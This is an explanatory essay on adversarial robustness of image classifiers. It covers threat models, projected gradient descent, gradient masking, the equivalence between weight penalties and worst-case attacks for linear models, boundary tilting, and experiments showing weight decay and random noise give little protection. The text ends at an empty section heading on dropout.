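# Why standard regularisation does not make classifiers robust, and what a theory for choosing it would need

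## What robustness and regularisation mean

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as images, into a fixed set of classes. Machine learning produces one by adjusting the program's numerical weights until it labels a set of training examples correctly. Regularisation refers to techniques that steer this process towards weights that also work on new examples from the same source. A classifier is adversarially robust if it keeps its label when somebody makes a small change to the input to cause a mistake. Ordinary training can produce a classifier that makes few errors on new examples but has almost no robustness.

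*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple example, a logistic regression model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images of 28 by 28 pixels. Logistic regression multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and takes the sign of the total (the score) as its answer. The model got 1.6% of the images wrong. The researchers then shifted each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 for blank paper to 1 for ink. They made each pixel lighter or darker depending on the sign of its weight, so that every shift pushed the score towards the wrong digit. The model got 99% of these altered images wrong. People can still read them easily, because nearly every original pixel is close to 0 or 1 and a shift of 0.25 does not turn ink into paper. The model fails because the 784 shifts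 all push the score the same way, although each one changes it only slightly.

### The attacker and the errors

A threat model is the set of input changes that the attacker may make. It usually contains every change whose norm is at most ε, the perturbation budget. A norm measures the size of a list of numbers, here the changes to the pixels. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

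The choice of norm determines which changes an attacker can make. Shifting all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.25 gives a change of size 0.25 in ℓ∞ and 7 in ℓ2. Turning one blank pixel fully black gives a change of size 1 in both. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.25 can therefore make the first change but not the second. An ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 1 can blacken the one pixel, but spreading that budget evenly over the image moves each pixel by less than 0.04.

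Both norms are rough proxies for visual similarity. Rotating a photograph slightly hardly alters how it looks but produces a large change in either norm. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) focused on ℓ∞ in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* and left fuller notions of perceptual similarity to later work.

Robustness also depends on what the attacker knows. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the white-box setting, in which the attacker knows the network's architecture, its weights and the details of any defence, but not the random numbers the defence draws at test time. The white-box setting is the more demanding test, because a defence that truly holds there also holds against a black-box attacker, who knows less.

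Once the threat model is fixed, a classifier has two error rates. Standard error is the share of unaltered test inputs that it misclassifies. Robust error is the share that it misclassifies after the worst allowed change to each. Leaving the input alone is one of the allowed changes, so robust error can never be the lower of the two. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, gave the difference a name, boundary error. It is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, the surface where its label switches:

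$$R_{\text{robust}} = R_{\text{standard}} + R_{\text{boundary}}$$

For the 3s and 7s, the 99% error rate under attack consists of the 1.6% of images that the model misclassifies without an attack and the 97.4% that it misclassifies only when they are attacked.

An artificial example from the same paper shows how much the two terms can differ. Inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label flips every ε along the line. A classifier that follows the true rule exactly has a standard error of 0, but its boundary error is 100% because every input lies within ε of a flip. A classifier that answers "positive" to everything has a standard error of 50% and no boundary to cross, so its robust error is also 50%. This second classifier is useless, yet its robust error is lower than that of the first. The example also shows that the definition assumes no allowed change alters the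 true class. That assumption is reasonable for a digit at ε = 0.25 but false on this line, where an allowed change can move an input to a point that belongs to the other class.

### Regularisers and their purpose

A regulariser is anything added to training that favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The older and narrower meaning is a penalty term. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, writes the quantity to minimise as E + λΩ, where E is the error on the training data, Ω is large for solutions the designer wants to discourage, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Jeong and Han's lecture slides, *Regularization*, quote a textbook definition that covers any change to a learning algorithm meant to reduce its generalisation error but not its training error. Generalisation error is the expected error on new inputs, which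 experimenters estimate with test examples from the same source as the training data.

Such a preference matters because large networks can interpolate, which means they can fit every training example, including those with wrong labels. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated this with random labels. When many settings of the weights fit the training set perfectly, we cannot use the training error to choose among them, even though they may make different predictions on new inputs.

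Weight decay, also called the ℓ2 or ridge penalty, is the most common penalty and is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. It gets its name because the penalty alone would shrink the weights a little towards zero at each training step, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* explains. *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization* (Krogh and Hertz, 1991) explains why it helps in linear networks. The penalty selects the smallest weight vector that solves the task, which removes components irrelevant to the task, and at the right strength it also reduces the effect of noise in the labels. An ℓ1 penalty is instead proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. Its pull on a weight does not weaken as the weight shrinks, so it tends to set many weights to exactly zero and leave a model that depends on few inputs.

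Dropout randomly omits a network's hidden units during training. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) introduced it with a 50% chance of omitting each unit each time a training example passes through. Training therefore cannot depend on particular units being present to correct another unit's errors. At test time all the units are present, so their outgoing weights are halved to compensate.

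The trainer can also add noise to the inputs, using a new random vector each time an example is presented. This makes it harder for the network to fit the exact point. Bishop proved that, for small noise, adding this noise amounts to penalising the squared derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs.

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, such as mirrored or cropped images. *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* (DeVries and Taylor, 2017) introduced cutout, which blanks a square at a random position in each image. The main aim was to handle occlusion. Objects in real scenes often hide parts of one another, so a classifier should use the whole image instead of a few telling details. *Mixup* (Zhang, Cisse and colleagues, 2017) proposed training on weighted averages of two examples and of their labels. An image made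 of 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. This favours networks whose outputs change linearly between training examples.

*Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization* (2018) argues that data augmentation should be classed with implicit regularisers rather than with weight decay and dropout. The broad definition above covers it either way, since augmentation changes which of the well-fitting solutions training arrives at.

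In early stopping, as Rice, Wong and Kolter describe it in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), the trainer tracks performance on held-out examples and uses it to decide when to stop training. Training ends before the network has fitted the training set as closely as it could. Early stopping adds no penalty, but Bishop pointed out close similarities between it, input noise and explicit penalties in *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* (1995).

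Implicit regularisation is a preference for certain solutions that comes from the training algorithm rather than a penalty term. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers the training loss, the measure of error that training minimises. In a linear model, each move is a combination of training examples. If the weights start at zero and end by fitting every label, they are therefore the solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm, even though the loss includes no penalty on the norm.

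Nearly all of these methods were designed only to narrow the gap between training and test error on data from a single source. Mixup is a partial exception, because it was meant to reduce sensitivity to adversarial examples as well as memorisation of training data.

### Training against the attacker

Adversarial training puts the attacker into the training objective. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimum over weights of a maximum over input changes:

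$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an input with label y, S for the threat model, δ for one allowed change and L for the loss. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the change that increases the loss most. In the outer minimum, the trainer looks for weights that keep the loss low even under that change. In practice, the trainer alternates between the two steps, first attacking each example in a batch using the current weights, then taking an ordinary gradient step on the weights with the attacked examples in place of the originals.

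The usual method for the inner problem is projected gradient descent (PGD). It holds the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which each pixel should move to make the loss grow. For an ℓ∞ threat model, one step is

$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L),\; -\varepsilon,\; \varepsilon\big)$$

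Suppose the budget is 8/255, the step size α is 2/255 and the attack has already raised one pixel by 7/255. If making that pixel brighter would increase the loss, the step raises the change to 9/255, and clipping (the "projection") brings it back to 8/255. Another pixel, with a change of −3/255 and a negative derivative, moves to −5/255 and is not clipped. The attack starts from a random point within the budget and repeats the step several times, recomputing the gradient each time. Under an ℓ2 threat model, the step follows the gradient itself rather than its sign, and the projection scales the whole change down to length ε whenever it is longer than that.

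The attack on the 3s and 7s was the fast gradient sign method, a one-step version of PGD that uses the whole perturbation budget at once. For logistic regression, one step reaches the exact worst case, because the best direction for each pixel depends only on the sign of its weight and the true label. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the input moves, so the attacker has to keep recomputing it, and even then PGD may miss the true maximum of the loss. The error measured under PGD is therefore a lower bound on robust error, although papers commonly report it as robust error.

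Adversarial training requires several extra gradient computations per update and is prone to robust overfitting, in which robust test error rises while robust training error keeps falling. It can be combined with the other techniques. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) studies an objective that contains both the inner maximum and a separate penalty on the weights, so the designer must choose both the kind of penalty and its strength.

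### Margins, slopes and misleading gradients

The input margin is the distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently, measured in the norm of the threat model. Boundary error is the share of correctly classified inputs whose margin is no larger than the budget. For a linear classifier, the margin is the absolute value of the score divided by the dual norm of the weights, which is the ℓ1 norm for ℓ∞ attacks and the ℓ2 norm for ℓ2 attacks. Deep networks have no such simple formula, so researchers use bounds on the margin or the results of attacks.

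One way to get a bound is to use the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees* (2024) uses it to turn a limit on the input change into a limit on the score change. If the constant is B, no input change of size ε can move the score by more than Bε, so a correct answer is safe if its score is further than that from zero. A large B does not show that a network is fragile, because the network may be steep only in a region far from any data and flat around the inputs that matter. A small B does not prove robustness either. Halving all the weights and the bias of a linear classifier halves B, but it also halves every score and leaves the decision boundary unchanged.

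Testing a model with attacks can overestimate its robustness because of gradient masking, where the model's gradients fail to guide the attack to changes that would cause errors. For instance, if a network's output probabilities saturate, the loss and its gradient can round to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow even though a small change to the input would cause an error. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) calls gradient masking one of the most common reasons why a defence appears to work and later breaks.

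Athalye and colleagues list symptoms of obfuscated gradients. One-step attacks may do better than iterative ones, or black-box attacks better than white-box ones. Random search may find adversarial examples where PGD finds none. Raising the perturbation budget may not raise the attack's success rate, or an attack with an unlimited budget may still fail on some inputs, which should be impossible. Regularisers need checking for these symptoms as much as purpose-built defences do, since a penalty that flattens the loss around the data could defeat a weak attack without moving the decision boundary. Athalye and colleagues also note that one successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

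### Average case and worst case

Weight decay, dropout, random noise and early stopping contain no maximum over δ. Goodfellow and colleagues note that standard supervised training in general does not specify that the resulting function should resist attack. Random noise perturbs the input, but it typically has a much smaller effect than an attack with the same change per pixel. For example, if a linear score has 784 pixels as input and every weight has size w, shifting each pixel up or down by ε at random typically changes the score by about 28εw, because most of the shifts cancel. An attacker who chooses the direction of each shift can change it by 784εw.

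There are still reasons to expect standard regularisation to help somewhat. Smaller weights limit how far a given input change can move the score, and input noise, by Bishop's equivalence, penalises steep responses. Whether either one widens the input margin depends on the model, the norm of the attack and which solution training reaches among those the penalty leaves open. Vilucchio and colleagues observe that even for adversarial training of simple models, there are no simple guidelines on how such design choices affect the outcome. A theory still needs to explain why a regulariser built for the average case would protect against the worst case at all, and under which conditions it does.

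## Linear classifiers, where a weight penalty can equal protection against an attacker

A linear classifier has weights w and constant b, and each label y is either +1 or −1. For an input x, the signed score y(w·x + b) is positive when the classifier is right. An attacker who adds δ to the input changes the signed score by y(w·δ). This change does not depend on x, so we can calculate the worst attack exactly.

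### The worst case for a linear score

The dual norm of the weights is the largest change in the score that an attack of size 1 can cause:

$$\|w\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\|\le 1} w\cdot\delta$$

An attack's effect is proportional to its size, so the worst attack of size ε lowers the signed score by exactly ε‖w‖\*. The attack succeeds if this drop is larger than the original signed score.

Under an ℓ∞ threat model, pixel i can contribute at most ε|wᵢ| to the drop, and the sign attack on the 3s and 7s reaches this maximum at every pixel. The total drop is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the dual of ℓ∞ is the ℓ1 norm. Under ℓ2, w·δ cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), and it equals that product when δ is parallel to w, so the ℓ2 norm is its own dual. An ℓ1 threat model limits the total absolute change across all pixels. The attacker does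 best to change only the pixel with the largest absolute weight, so the dual of ℓ1 is the ℓ∞ norm, which is the size of that weight. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, found the same three shapes of attack for neural networks, with the gradient of the loss in place of the weights.

The attacker can also cause any smaller change, so an ℓ2 attack can change the score by any amount from −ε‖w‖₂ to ε‖w‖₂. This reduces the search over all input changes to choosing one number, and *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) uses this simplification to analyse adversarial training. The formulas assume that pixels may leave their valid range, as *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) points out. If the attacker must keep every pixel between 0 and 1, ε‖w‖\* is only an upper bound on the drop.

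### Two classifiers that weight decay cannot tell apart

Suppose classifier A has a single weight of 1 and classifier B has 400 weights of 0.05. Both have an ℓ2 norm of 1 (for B, 400 × 0.05² = 1), so weight decay penalises them equally, but their ℓ1 norms are 1 and 20.

| Attack with ε = 0.1 | Norm of the weights that matters | Drop in A's score | Drop in B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | 0.1 | 2 |
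| ℓ2 | ℓ2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 0.005 |

Both classifiers can give the same input a signed score of 1, A from one pixel with value 1 and B from 400 pixels with value 0.05 each. An ℓ∞ attacker needs a budget of 1 to bring A's score to zero, but only 0.05 for B. An ℓ1 attacker also needs a budget of 1 for A, but 20 for B. Which classifier is more robust therefore depends on the attack.

An ℓ1 penalty would favour A by a factor of 20. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* reports a matching result for binary linear classifiers, where having few non-zero weights is tied to robustness against ℓ∞ attacks but seems unrelated to robustness measured in ℓ2.

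Spam filters face the opposite problem, because a spammer would rather change a few words than the whole message. In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) tested this case on a spam filter that checks for 200 terms and a detector of malicious PDF files that counts 114 keywords. They trained linear classifiers with different penalties and let the attacker alter more and more features. The classifier with an ℓ∞ penalty, which favours even weights like B's, lost performance most slowly. On the PDF files, however, classifiers with more even weights were not reliably more secure, because the attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removal might break the file, and a norm treats increases and decreases alike.

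### The penalty inside the loss

Logistic regression uses the loss log(1 + e^−m), where m is the signed score. This loss always falls as m rises, so the attack that lowers the score most also raises the loss most. We can therefore replace the inner maximum of adversarial training by its exact value. For ℓ∞ attacks, the objective becomes

$$\min_{w,b}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, \log\!\Big(1+\exp\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w\cdot x+b)\big)\Big)$$

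Goodfellow and colleagues derived this objective, but their printed version also multiplies the ε‖w‖₁ term by the label, which would make the attack lower the loss on negative examples. In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) traced the error to a missing label in the formula for the attack.

The objective resembles logistic regression with an ordinary ℓ1 penalty:

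$$\min_{w,b}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, \log\!\Big(1+\exp\big(-y(w\cdot x+b)\big)\Big) + \lambda\|w\|_1$$

Adversarial training puts the norm inside the loss, while the ℓ1 penalty is added outside it. The penalty always pushes ‖w‖₁ down with strength λ. In adversarial training, each example pushes it down with strength ε/(1 + e^m′), where m′ is the example's signed score after the attack. This strength is about 0.99ε when m′ = −5, 0.5ε when m′ = 0 and 0.007ε when m′ = 5, so it nearly vanishes once an example withstands the attack comfortably. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore regard the ℓ1 penalty as the more pessimistic of the two, since its strength stays the same however large the margin.

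They add that the fading is not guaranteed. A model that underfits never reaches large margins, and adversarial training then makes the underfitting worse. Galloway and colleagues argue that this happens in practice unless ε is small. In their runs on handwritten 3s and 7s with ε = 0.25, most of the training took place where the loss is nearly linear, so the term inside the loss acted just like an added penalty of strength ε.

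With more than two classes, the ℓ1 penalty overestimates the damage an attacker can do even more. It treats each class's score as if the attacker could push it separately, although usually no single input change is the worst one for every class. Goodfellow and colleagues expect a still larger overestimate in deep networks, where they found no ℓ1 coefficient that helped.

### The attacker who matches a penalty outside the loss

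For support vector machines there is an attacker for whom the outside penalty is exactly right. A support vector machine is a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss, which is zero for signed scores of 1 or more and rises in a straight line below that. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that the following two problems are equivalent for m training examples, where [z]₊ means the larger of z and 0:

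$$\min_{w,b}\;\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le c}\;\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[1-y_i(w\cdot(x_i+\delta_i)+b)\big]_+$$

$$\min_{w,b}\; c\|w\|_* + \sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\big]_+$$

The proof first shows that an attacker with a total budget of c can raise the summed hinge loss by at most c‖w‖\*, because moving example i by δᵢ raises its loss by at most ‖w‖\* times the size of δᵢ. It then shows that the attacker can reach this limit if the training data are not linearly separable. In that case, every choice of w and b leaves at least one example on the wrong side. That example's loss is already on the linear part of the hinge, so the attacker can reach the limit by using the whole budget to move it.

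The theorem assumes a linear score, the hinge loss and training data that no linear classifier separates. The set of allowed changes must also be bounded and symmetric, as every norm ball is. If the data are separable, c‖w‖\* is only an upper bound on the loss the attacker can add, because the attacker may have to use up part of the budget before causing any loss. The standard support vector machine penalises the squared norm, but with a suitably changed coefficient it has the same solution as one that penalises the norm itself.

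The attacker in this theorem has one budget for the entire training set. With 1,000 examples and c = 5, he may move one example by 5 or all of them by 0.005 each. In adversarial training with ε = 0.1, he may move every example by up to 0.1, for a total of 100. Xu and colleagues obtain the same penalty even for an attacker who can move only one example, by up to c. The equivalence therefore does not show that a support vector machine protects each input against changes of size c.

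The theorem is easy to misread. The abstract of *Gaussian Robust Classification* (Ginodi, 2010) describes the adversary as moving points within a ball of fixed radius, though the thesis later states correctly that the points share a budget.

A strong enough penalty can still protect against an attacker with a separate budget for each example. The attack raises each of the m hinge losses by at most ε‖w‖\*, so adding a penalty of mε‖w‖\* to the summed loss gives an upper bound on the adversarial training loss. The bound is exact when every example has a signed score of 1 or less before the attack. For examples with higher scores, the attack raises the loss by less than the ε‖w‖\* that the penalty adds. Xu and colleagues consider a coefficient overly conservative if it grows with the number of examples.

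*Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) proved a similar equivalence for the logistic loss. Its attacker can alter the distribution of the training data within a Wasserstein distance ε, where the Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the attacker cannot change labels, the worst loss he can cause equals the ordinary loss plus ε‖w‖\*. This holds even when the data are separable, because he can move a tiny fraction of an example very far, to where the logistic loss is almost a straight line. *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (2016) also derives penalised logistic regression and the support vector machine from this kind of attacker.

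*Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (2026) shows that, for models that predict a number, the form of the penalty can also depend on how the budget is shared among examples. Limiting the largest distance that any example moves gives adversarial training. Limiting the average squared distance, with distances measured in ℓ∞, gives the square-root Lasso, which adds an ℓ1 penalty to the root of the mean squared error.

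### Penalties and adversarial training on the same digits

Galloway and colleagues repeated the attack on the 3s and 7s, again with ε = 0.25, against models trained in other ways. The table compares their results with those for Goodfellow's model. For the "centroid start", they set the initial weights to the difference between the average 3 and the average 7.

| Training | Error without attack | Error under attack |
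|---|---|---|
| No penalty (Goodfellow and colleagues) | 1.6% | 99% |
| ℓ2 penalty, λ = 0.05, centroid start | 4% | 59% |
| ℓ2 penalty, λ = 3.25, random start | about 4% | 64% |
| ℓ1 penalty, λ = 3.25, random start | about 4% | 43% |
| Adversarial training, ε = 0.25 | about 4% | about 29% |

Among the models with about 4% ordinary error, the ranking matches the theory. The ℓ1 penalty, which uses the dual norm of the attack, does better than ℓ2, and adversarial training, which has the right norm and the right budget for each example, does best. However, the comparison covers only one pair of digits, and using the same λ does not make ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties equally strong. Vilucchio and colleagues give a more general answer to which penalty suits which attack.

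The adversarially trained model's weights were concentrated on a few pixels, like A's, and an attacker who set a small number of well-chosen pixels to full ink reduced its accuracy to chance. The model trained without a defence withstood that attack, and the one with the ℓ2 penalty and centroid start was reasonably robust to both attacks. Galloway and colleagues conclude that weight decay is the sounder method, but by their numbers adversarial training is better when the attack is known in advance to be ℓ∞.

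Much of the result in the second row of the table came from the centroid start. Before any penalty was applied, the initial weights already had an attacked error of about 60% and an ordinary error of 5.2%. This suggests that the direction of the weight vector matters at least as much as its size.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, based their explanation on that direction. They argued that having many pixels does not by itself make a linear classifier fragile, because more pixels allow a larger drop in the score but also raise the score itself. To test this, they enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a support vector machine on each version. Both had an error of 2.7%, and the attacks that fooled them on 99% of the digits looked equally strong to the eye.

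Their own account starts from the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an input to the class whose average image is closer. Its weight vector points from one class average to the other. Any other linear classifier is tilted away from it by some angle θ. If the classes have averages i and j and equal numbers of examples, the average signed ℓ2 distance from the training examples to the boundary is

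$$\bar d = \tfrac12\,\|j-i\|\cos\theta$$

This distance is largest with no tilt and shrinks to zero as θ approaches a right angle.

A classifier can tilt a long way without losing accuracy if it tilts along a direction in which the data hardly vary. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (Tanay, Andrews and Griffin, 2018) gives the simplest case. Let u be a unit vector along which the data do not vary, so that u·x = 0 for every natural image, and replace the weights w by w + ku. Every natural image keeps its score, but the weight vector gets longer as k grows. An image's distance to the boundary is its score divided by that length, so the boundary moves closer. If w has length 1 and is at right angles to u, setting k = 10 brings the boundary about ten times closer to every image. When k was raised from 0 to 100 in a classifier of 3s and 7s, the test error stayed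 at 2.0% while the change needed to fool the classifier kept shrinking.

The data need not be completely flat in the chosen direction. Tanay and Griffin calculated an example where the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other. Tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the label of only 0.2% of the points, but by the formula above it can cut the average distance to about a sixth.

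Training produces such tilts when it fits noise. Tanay and Griffin made two classes of images that a linear classifier could separate easily, then replaced 5% of the images with random pixels. A support vector machine trained with a penalty misclassified 2.2% of the training images, and its boundary tilted by 3% of a right angle. Without the penalty, it fitted every training image, including the random ones, and its boundary tilted by 97% of a right angle. The boundary had tilted along a direction of low variance in which the random images happened to fall on the correct sides. On the 3s and 7s, weakening the penalty in seven steps raised the tilt from 4.8% to 92% of a right angle. The test error was lowest at an intermediate penalty strength.

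### When weight decay corrects the tilt

Shrinking the weights does not move a linear boundary, so weight decay must work by changing which boundary training selects. Tanay and Griffin (2018) explain how in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*. An example's signed score is its signed distance from the boundary multiplied by ‖w‖₂. When the weights are large, even a short distance on the correct side gives a high score and a negligible loss, so only misclassified examples count and training tilts the boundary to fit them. When the penalty keeps the weights small, all scores are close to zero, where the loss is almost linear. Every example then counts about equally, and minimising the loss means maximising the average signed distance, which leads to the nearest-centroid classifier.

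Weight decay therefore corrects a tilt that comes from fitting a few noisy examples, if the penalty is strong enough for training to leave those examples misclassified. But some tilts improve accuracy, because the most accurate boundary need not be the nearest-centroid one. A penalty that removes such a tilt increases the distance to the boundary but also causes more errors. When the penalty is extremely strong, the support vector machine also places its boundary badly between the classes, and the error becomes very high.

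The penalty must also apply to the original pixels. In their 2016 paper, Tanay and Griffin tried two common preprocessing methods, each time choosing the penalty that gave the best performance. After rescaling each pixel separately, the classifier had a test error of 1.2% but a tilt of 95% of a right angle. After whitening, which rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction, the error was 1.5% and the tilt was practically a full right angle. An imperceptible change was then enough to fool it. This happens because the penalty applies to the weights on the rescaled data, which can be much smaller than the equivalent weights on the original pixels. If the data have a standard deviation of 0.001 in some direction, whitening stretches that direction a thousandfold, so a weight of 1 on the stretched data equals a weight of 1,000 on the original.

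Correcting the tilt protects against ℓ2 attacks, since the distances in this account are Euclidean, but it may do little against ℓ∞ attacks. If two class averages differ by 0.1 in each of 400 pixels and nowhere else, an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.05 can move either average onto the boundary of the nearest-centroid classifier, B, even though B has no tilt.

### Which premises fail in deep networks

A deep network has no single weight vector. The gradient of the score can stand in for one only close to a given input, so ε times the gradient's dual norm only approximates the worst drop. Shaham and colleagues note that finding the exact worst change is intractable in general. *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* (Gao, Chen and Kleywegt, 2017) extended the link between Wasserstein attackers and penalties to a broad class of losses, including non-convex ones. In this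 broader setting, the equivalence holds only asymptotically, and the penalty is on the norm of the gradient instead of the weights.

Weight decay controls that gradient only indirectly. It shrinks the weights of each layer, while the gradient depends on products of the layers and on which hidden units are active at the input. If a network has no normalisation layers and no bias terms, halving the weights in all of its l layers divides every output by 2^l and does not change any predicted label. As in the linear case, any benefit has to come from how the smaller scale affects training.

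The theorem on support vector machines also requires training data that the model cannot separate, but large networks can fit even random labels. The proof applies the attacker's budget to a misclassified example, and without one it gives only an upper bound. Xu and colleagues met this problem with some kernel methods, which train a linear classifier on transformed inputs, because the widely used Gaussian kernel always makes the transformed data separable. Their kernel theorem also assumes an attacker who changes the transformed data rather than the original input.

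Tilting may well have a counterpart in networks, but the evidence is indirect. Tanay and colleagues altered the first layer of a four-layer network trained on photographs of house numbers, making it respond strongly to directions of low variance. Accuracy stayed at 92.0%, while the median ℓ2 size of the change needed to fool the network fell from 1.5 to 0.067. This shows that accuracy on natural images can hide such a weakness, but not that ordinary training creates one, because the researchers introduced the weakness deliberately. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that standard networks do tilt in this way and that adversarial training removes the tilt. Tanay and Griffin found that weight decay helped less the more non-linear the model was, and they could not say whether better tuning would overcome this.

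## What weight decay, dropout and noise do for networks trained on clean data

Researchers have mostly had to measure how a regulariser affects a deep network's robustness because they cannot derive it. In the basic experiment, they train two networks on unaltered data, one with the regulariser and one without, then attack both and compare the results. In most of these experiments the regulariser made little difference, and several of the larger gains disappeared under a stronger attack.

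### Weight decay and the smallest successful attack

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that would make a classifier mislabel each MNIST training image. They measured this change, the distortion, as the root mean square change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the average distortion needed to reduce training-set accuracy to zero.

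| Classifier | Weight decay (λ) | Test error | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear | 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear | 1 | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 0.00001 or less | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0.00001 or less | 1.54% | 0.065 |

Among the linear classifiers, making weight decay 10,000 times stronger a little more than doubled the distortion but nearly tripled the test error. The first hundredfold increase raised the distortion by about 60% and added only two percentage points of test error. The networks with hidden layers made far fewer mistakes than any of the linear classifiers, yet an attacker could fool them with changes about as small as those that fooled the least regularised linear classifier. Szegedy and colleagues gave these networks only very weak penalties, so we cannot tell from the table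 what strong weight decay would do for a network.

Goodfellow and colleagues put an ℓ1 penalty, the kind that matches an ℓ∞ attack, on the first layer of a maxout network, in which each hidden unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums of its inputs. Even a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth of the budget (ε = 0.25) that worked well in adversarial training, was too large, and training got stuck above 5% error on the training set. Smaller coefficients let training succeed but brought no benefit. Galloway and colleagues object that this is a single result, from a network of unreported depth, and that the penalty may have been combined with adversarial training.

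### Why random noise does not prepare a network for an attack

Training on noisy images looks like a more direct defence, because any attack within the budget is also a possible noise pattern. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST with maxout networks, attacking them with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.25.

| Training | Error under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
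| Ordinary | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Every pixel shifted up or down by ε at random | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Every pixel shifted by a random amount between −ε and ε | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Adversarial training | 17.9% | 81.4% |

Neither kind of noise made a real difference. The adversarially trained network had the advantage of size, with 1,600 units per layer instead of the original 240, and a one-step attack probably understates its robust error, but neither is likely to explain a gap of about 70 percentage points.

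Random noise fails to make classifiers robust because it almost never points in the direction an attacker would choose. For a linear score with weights w, and noise η that shifts each pixel up or down by ε at random, the expected value of w·η is zero whatever the weights are, because each pixel's contribution is equally likely to be positive or negative. With 784 equal weights, as in the earlier example, an attack with the same change per pixel moves the score 28 times as far as the noise typically does. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of random numbers, the chance that a noise vector moves the score even half as far as the attack does is below 10⁻⁴², so a training run will almost certainly never include one that does.

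About half of all noise vectors push the score in the right direction and so make the example easier. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that noise often lowers the training loss for this reason. Averaged over many draws, the helpful and harmful shifts cancel, and only a second-order effect remains. For logistic regression and small ε, the noise raises the expected loss on an example by about

$$\tfrac12\,\varepsilon^2\,p(1-p)\,\|w\|_2^2$$

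where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. This is Bishop's equivalence in its simplest form. The term penalises the ℓ2 norm of the weights, whereas protection against an ℓ∞ attack calls for a small ℓ1 norm. It also fades as the model grows confident: at p = 0.99, the factor p(1−p) is only about 0.01.

Networks show the same gap between random and chosen changes. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors in Szegedy and colleagues' network with 100-unit layers, while attacks with an average distortion of 0.058 fooled it on every image. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network to assign no class to images of pure Gaussian noise. It made no errors on fresh noise, but a single gradient-sign step from a noise image could fool it.

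Goodfellow and colleagues describe adversarial training as a search among the noisy versions of each image for those that are hardest for the network to classify. On this view, adversarial training and training with random noise draw on the same set of altered images, but adversarial training finds the useful ones far more efficiently.

### Dropout, averaging and the directions that networks share

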